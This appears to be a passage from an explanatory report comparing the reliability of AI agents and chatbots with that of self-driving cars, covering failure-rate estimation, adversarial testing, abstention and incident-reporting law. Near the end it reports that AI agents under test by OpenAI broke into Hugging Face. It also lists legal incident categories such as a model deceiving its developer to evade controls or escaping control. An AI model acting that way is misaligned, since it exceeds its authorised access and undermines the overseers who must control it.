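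The usual measure of progress in agents is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. If an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of work, every doubling would halve that chance, and another nine of reliability would take 7 to 20 months, several times as fast as Tesla's progress.

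The assumption is doubtful, however. Toby Ord, a philosopher who first proposed it, withdrew it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The chance of failure seems to be highest early in a task. A common formula for this is

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the work goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Take an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. This is the longest task it could complete 99% of the time:

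| κ | Longest task at 99% reliability |
|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 14 minutes |
| 0.9 | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 | 50 seconds |

These calculations extrapolate the curve far beyond the measured data, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to high reliability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also warns that an apparent fall in risk may not be real. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others nearly impossible, failures on the nearly impossible ones can make the average risk start high and then fall, even if the risk within each task is constant.

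METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates how much tasks differ. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been similar to each other.

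Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability more directly, running 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on each task five times. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets only 0.36. Agents failed less often over the period because accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures of robustness and self-knowledge, improved only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them, which is why an agent that always fails can have perfect consistency.

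In a blog post about an earlier version of *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they too expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They think agents that work unsupervised on high-stakes tasks need three to five nines of accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They admit they could be wrong. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though they don't believe the trend is linear.

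Extra nines can take little extra computing when a task splits into small steps with clear answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting among language models at every step of a puzzle, and they completed more than a million steps without a mistake. If a model gets a step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, a gain of one and a half nines for three times the computing. But voting can't correct an error the model makes every time, and most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were of that kind.

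Nobody has properly tested Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, because that would require measuring effort as well as failures. AI companies' spending has grown so much that nines could arrive faster even if he is right. The results so far fit his view that a system can be impressive long before it is dependable, but they don't establish his claim about effort.

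### Visible failures and frequent failures

Anyone can test a chatbot thousands of times without endangering anybody, then publish the worst answer. If a chatbot fails on a type of question once in 10,000 attempts, someone who uses a script to ask it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Other people can then copy the question and try it themselves, which is how the car wash puzzle spread.

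Someone looking for a rare driving failure has to encounter it on the road or simulate it. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, even a fleet driving 3 million miles a week would encounter it only about every three weeks, and outsiders might never hear of it if nobody crashed or got stuck. They also couldn't easily reproduce it, because they would need the same car, software and scene.

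The number of embarrassing examples online is therefore a poor measure of how often a system fails. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and makes a silly mistake on one in 100,000, or 1,000 a day. If the fleet makes a silly mistake every 100,000 miles, it makes about 30 a week. The chatbot would produce far more embarrassing examples, but that wouldn't show it was less reliable, because a question and a mile are different units.

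Chatbots can also look better than they are because their failures are often less visible than those of self-driving cars. A stranded car blocks the people behind it, who can film it, while a plausible wrong date in a school essay may go unnoticed. Public examples of chatbot failures therefore tend to be funny and easy to repeat, and may not represent the errors that do the most harm.

Easy testing is still a safety advantage. Outsiders can find a chatbot's weakness before it hurts anyone, but most of what they know about Waymo's school bus and freeway failures comes from incidents on public roads and the reports that followed.

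### Is the contrast overdrawn?

Vance wrote in 2022 that self-driving systems combined several models within a larger framework, unlike GPT-3, which was a single trained model. But Waymo's cars now get most of their driving ability from large learned models, and companies add filters, monitoring, search and tools for running code to their language models. It would therefore be wrong to contrast carefully engineered cars with raw language models.

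Some language products had strict limits even then. Vance had worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs in which people approved every line in advance and the language model wasn't allowed to write any of the replies. A product like this has a much narrower domain than a driverless taxi.

People also remain involved in both technologies. Karpathy said that driverless taxis haven't removed the person but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. With chatbots, the person who catches the mistakes is usually the user. A taxi company pays its remote staff, while chatbot users check answers in their own time, so a chatbot company has less reason to reduce the checking.

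The added layers in language products do help with some failures. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and most agents coped well. Many were still sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and a backup tool can't help if the model has misunderstood the task.

Several of the differences therefore depend on the product. An agent that issues airline refunds has a narrow job, people mostly agree on the right answers, and its errors cost money. In these respects it is more like a driverless car than a general chatbot. The fallback is also no longer a clear advantage for cars, because hundreds of them needed help at the same time in San Francisco.

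General chatbots still differ from self-driving cars in that they face a wider range of inputs and many of the questions they receive have no agreed right answer. This also limits how much filters can help. A program can check whether a car's planned path would hit a wall, or whether code passes its tests, but no program can reliably check advice about a marriage.

The differences in counting, testing and law will remain however similar the models become, because they come from the conditions in which the models are used. Counting and law could change fairly quickly. AI companies could publish how many requests of each kind they receive and check a random sample of the answers, and legislators could require them to report serious errors. Testing will stay easier for language, since repeating a prompt costs almost nothing, while a closed freeway lane has to be staged or simulated.

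## Which methods from driving can be applied to language models?

The search for rare failures is the easiest method to borrow from driving because testing a language model costs very little. It is harder to estimate how often those failures happen, keep a product within safe limits, or report its mistakes, because these tasks depend on things that are easier to define for roads than for text.

### Searching for harder versions of a question

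Feng and colleagues made rare crashes common by training simulated cars to choose when to make a dangerous move. *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling; Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with word problems. It uses templates, including those from GSM-Symbolic, that have blanks for names and numbers. Earlier tests filled in the blanks at random. LPDS searches for the names and numbers that make the problem hardest for a model, while keeping the steps of the solution the same.

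The search needs a finer measure of trouble than right or wrong. Mondorf and colleagues collect about 200 variants of a problem that the model answered correctly and record its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it writes each answer. They then measure how far the activations for a new variant are from this group. With only one activation, h, the measure would be

distance = ((h − mean)/standard deviation)²

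If an activation averages 5 on correct answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 7 has a distance of 16. If the standard deviation is 2, the same value has a distance of 1. The real calculation covers thousands of activations at once. On GSM-Symbolic, a randomly chosen wrong answer from Llama 3.1 8B had a larger distance than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time.

The search changes one blank at a time. A quick calculation on the question alone picks out promising changes, and the model then answers the changed questions. The 16 variants with the largest distances go into the next round. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B typically got none of the 16 right.

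Mondorf and colleagues compared all the variants they tried during the search with the same number of random variants. Relative to the original questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 17.6% on the searched variants and 9.7% on the random ones. The accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5 72B fell by 9.0% and 2.2% respectively, so a random test would have made it look almost unaffected. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 2.3% even on the searched variants, but its accuracy on the hardest 5% was only 42%.

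Some of these losses may come from harder arithmetic, which Długosz found explained part of the original GSM-Symbolic result. LPDS can select awkward numbers, and many errors on moderately difficult variants were small calculation errors. Also, all seven models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

The failures are useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on variants it had got wrong, then tested it on templates left out of the training. Training on the easiest third of those variants raised its accuracy from 69% to 73%, while training on the hardest third raised it to 83%. Developers who train only on the easiest failures to find may miss much of the benefit.

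Unlike Feng and colleagues' simulations, LPDS can't estimate how often a model will fail in use, because nobody knows how often the names and numbers in word problems occur in the real world. Like CheckList, LPDS also searches only within templates that people have written, so it can't produce the car wash question from a template about peeling shrimps.

Outsiders can't see the activations of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But Mondorf and colleagues also tried a simpler measure that compares only the text of the answers, and it separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well.

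### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a model fails once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs will probably find nothing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such probabilities without testing millions of inputs. One of their approaches was importance sampling, the method engineers use with simulated traffic:

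probability of failure = average of F(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The average is over test inputs x. F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often x occurs in use, and q(x) is how often it occurs in a test designed to cause failures.

They used very small models, with one to four layers, and counted a "failure" whenever the model chose one particular unlikely token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs of each kind. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

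Importance sampling works only if the search finds at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton's other approach avoids this requirement by using the model's activations. They split the activations from each of 65,536 runs into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, which produced about 4.3 billion combinations. Their estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the unlikely token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The approach was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching among activations instead of texts.

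Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They extrapolated from a small test to a much larger number of queries. For each query, they measured the chance that the model's answer would show an unwanted behaviour. Let pₙ be the level that only one query in n reaches. They found that the highest chances roughly follow

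−log₁₀ pₙ = A/nᵈ

where A and d are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. If pₙ is written as 10⁻ᵏ, then k shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Here k falls from 4 to 3, so each further tenfold step multiplies it by three quarters:

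| One query in | k | Chance of a bad answer | Basis |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |

If the model had answered each test query only once, it would probably have given no bad answers. Yet the forecast is that, for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the model will give a bad answer about one time in every 50 it answers that query.

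Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value for the 2.1% in the table could be anywhere from 0.2% to 21%. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, so most of their errors overestimated the risk.

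Rare failures also become likely over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

The same formula could be used for ordinary mistakes if a program can mark the answers, but Jones and colleagues did not test this. The formula depends on finding queries that the model occasionally gets wrong. If a model always fails one odd type of question and always gets the others right, a test without that type will give no warning. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were on questions it got wrong every time, so such a forecast could miss them.

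Importance sampling and extrapolation both need a stated distribution of inputs, because a failure rate is the share of inputs from that distribution on which the model fails. In Wu and Hilton's formula, this distribution is p(x), and any error in it carries over to the estimate, as it does with simulated traffic. Wu and Hilton could state p(x) exactly because they generated the inputs themselves, for example by drawing English words at random, but nobody can write down the exact distribution of everything people ask a chatbot.

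Jones and colleagues don't need a formula, but they assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. A company could take its test queries from past use, but people find new uses for a model as it improves, and attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate their forecasts remain when queries change in these ways.

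### Staying within limits and handing over

A driverless car's operational design domain limits where and when the car may drive. A company can limit a language product similarly by testing it on certain tasks and passing everything else to a person. Some limits, such as input length, are easy to enforce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted letters exactly up to a certain length and then started guessing, so a product that uses it could refuse any list longer than those the company tested.

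Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce than limits on where a car drives. Waymo can tell from a map whether its car is on a freeway. An assistant that handles only airline refunds has to work out from the text whether a request is about a refund, and can get it wrong. The limit also doesn't restrict how customers write. "Don't cancel unless I wouldn't lose the deposit" is a request about a refund, and it contains the kind of negation that models misread.

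Within its limits, the product also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. How sure it should be depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and declining scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points if it answers, so it should answer only if

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

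*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, when free to decline, tended to answer if its confidence was above about 39%. By the formula, that would be sensible only if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. When the researchers told the model what threshold to use, it gave its own confidence too little weight. Its confidence had to rise by about three points to offset a two-point rise in the threshold, which made it somewhat too cautious. Instructions can therefore make a model decline more often without making it decline at the right times. *I-CALM* (2026) tries to improve this with prompts that encourage a model to decline when its confidence is low. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines whether open models follow a stated scoring rule, which is a stricter requirement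 than declining sometimes.

No threshold helps if the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Mondorf and colleagues tested a common measure of confidence, based on the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B gave to possible next words. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. LPDS instead uses the distance from correct answers, which distinguished them 74% to 80% of the time. A refund assistant might use that distance as a warning signal, since its makers could collect hundreds of correctly handled requests of each kind. A general chatbot has no such collection for a new kind of question.

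Handing requests over to people also creates work for them. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and would get 200 wrong. It hands staff the 500 where its confidence is lowest, which include 120 of those errors. It then makes 80 errors in the other 9,500, so its error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%. But staff also handle 380 requests that the assistant would have handled correctly. At three minutes each, the 500 requests take 25 hours of work a day. If a storm cancels hundreds of flights, the number of requests handed over could jump within an hour, as Waymo's requests for help did during the power cut.

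The assistant was relatively confident when it made the 80 remaining errors. Unusual requests may well be common among them, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as Koopman warns.

### What companies have to report

US regulators learn about many driverless car crashes because companies have to report them, currently under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents too. The California law's definitions and deadlines are in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

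| | Driverless car crashes | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Crashes with injuries, and most crashes with damage | "Critical safety incidents" | The same kinds of incident |
| Usual deadline | 5 days if serious, otherwise the middle of the next month | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What the public sees | Individual reports, with a few details withheld | A yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymous summary from 2028 |

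For cars, "serious" includes any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must also report minor crashes, such as when a driverless car scrapes a fence and does $50 of damage. The reporting deadline starts when the company learns of a possible crash, even if its only source is an unverified customer complaint or news story. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

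The AI laws cover much less. Under both, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.
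- A catastrophe happens, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

Neither law requires a developer to report an ordinary wrong answer, however much harm it does. This holds if a chatbot misreads a question about a drug dose and a patient is injured, if an agent overlooks the word "not" and deletes a company's records, or if a model makes the same mistake in thousands of tax returns.

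Legislators left these errors out because they were trying to prevent catastrophes. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The list also missed some dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

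The New York law mostly speeds up reporting. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White describe the 72-hour reporting deadline as one of the marked differences from California's law. But the text published by the New York State Senate defines an incident the same way California's law does, so it also excludes everyday errors.

Crash reports also have gaps. The order requires a report only when a vehicle hits something or someone, so it doesn't cover a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. A similar rule for chatbots that covered only proven harm would miss most of the comparable mistakes that warn of possible harm.

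A chatbot company also couldn't report the many errors that nobody notices, and checking a random sample of answers would only partly make up for this. If people checked 30,000 answers and found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 10,000. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could still make up to 10,000 serious errors a day. The company would therefore have to combine sampling with reports from users and larger samples of high-risk questions, such as those about medicine.

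### A safety case for a language product

SB 53 requires part of what a safety case for a language model would need. Developers of the largest models have to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The biggest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't require developers to show that a model is reliable in its intended uses.

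The makers of a refund assistant could write a fuller safety case. They might claim that it pays a wrong refund less than once in 10,000 requests, and support this by running it on 30,000 randomly chosen past requests and checking that it makes no wrong payments. They could use CheckList tests to cover negation and unusual dates, which may be scarce in those requests, and a search like LPDS to look for amounts and dates that cause errors. A separate program could compare each payment with the booking before it is sent. The makers would also need evidence that staff can keep up with handovers on the busiest days.

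This would be easier to keep up to date than a safety case for a car. When the company changes the model, it can quickly rerun all 30,000 requests, whereas Waymo can't drive its earlier miles again with new software.

A safety case is much harder to write for a general chatbot because the chatbot has no single stated use. Its developer could write separate safety cases for common uses such as translation or programming, each with its own standard of evidence. But people would also use the chatbot for things that none of these cases covered, and the developer would have to decide whether it should refuse those requests or answer them without that evidence.
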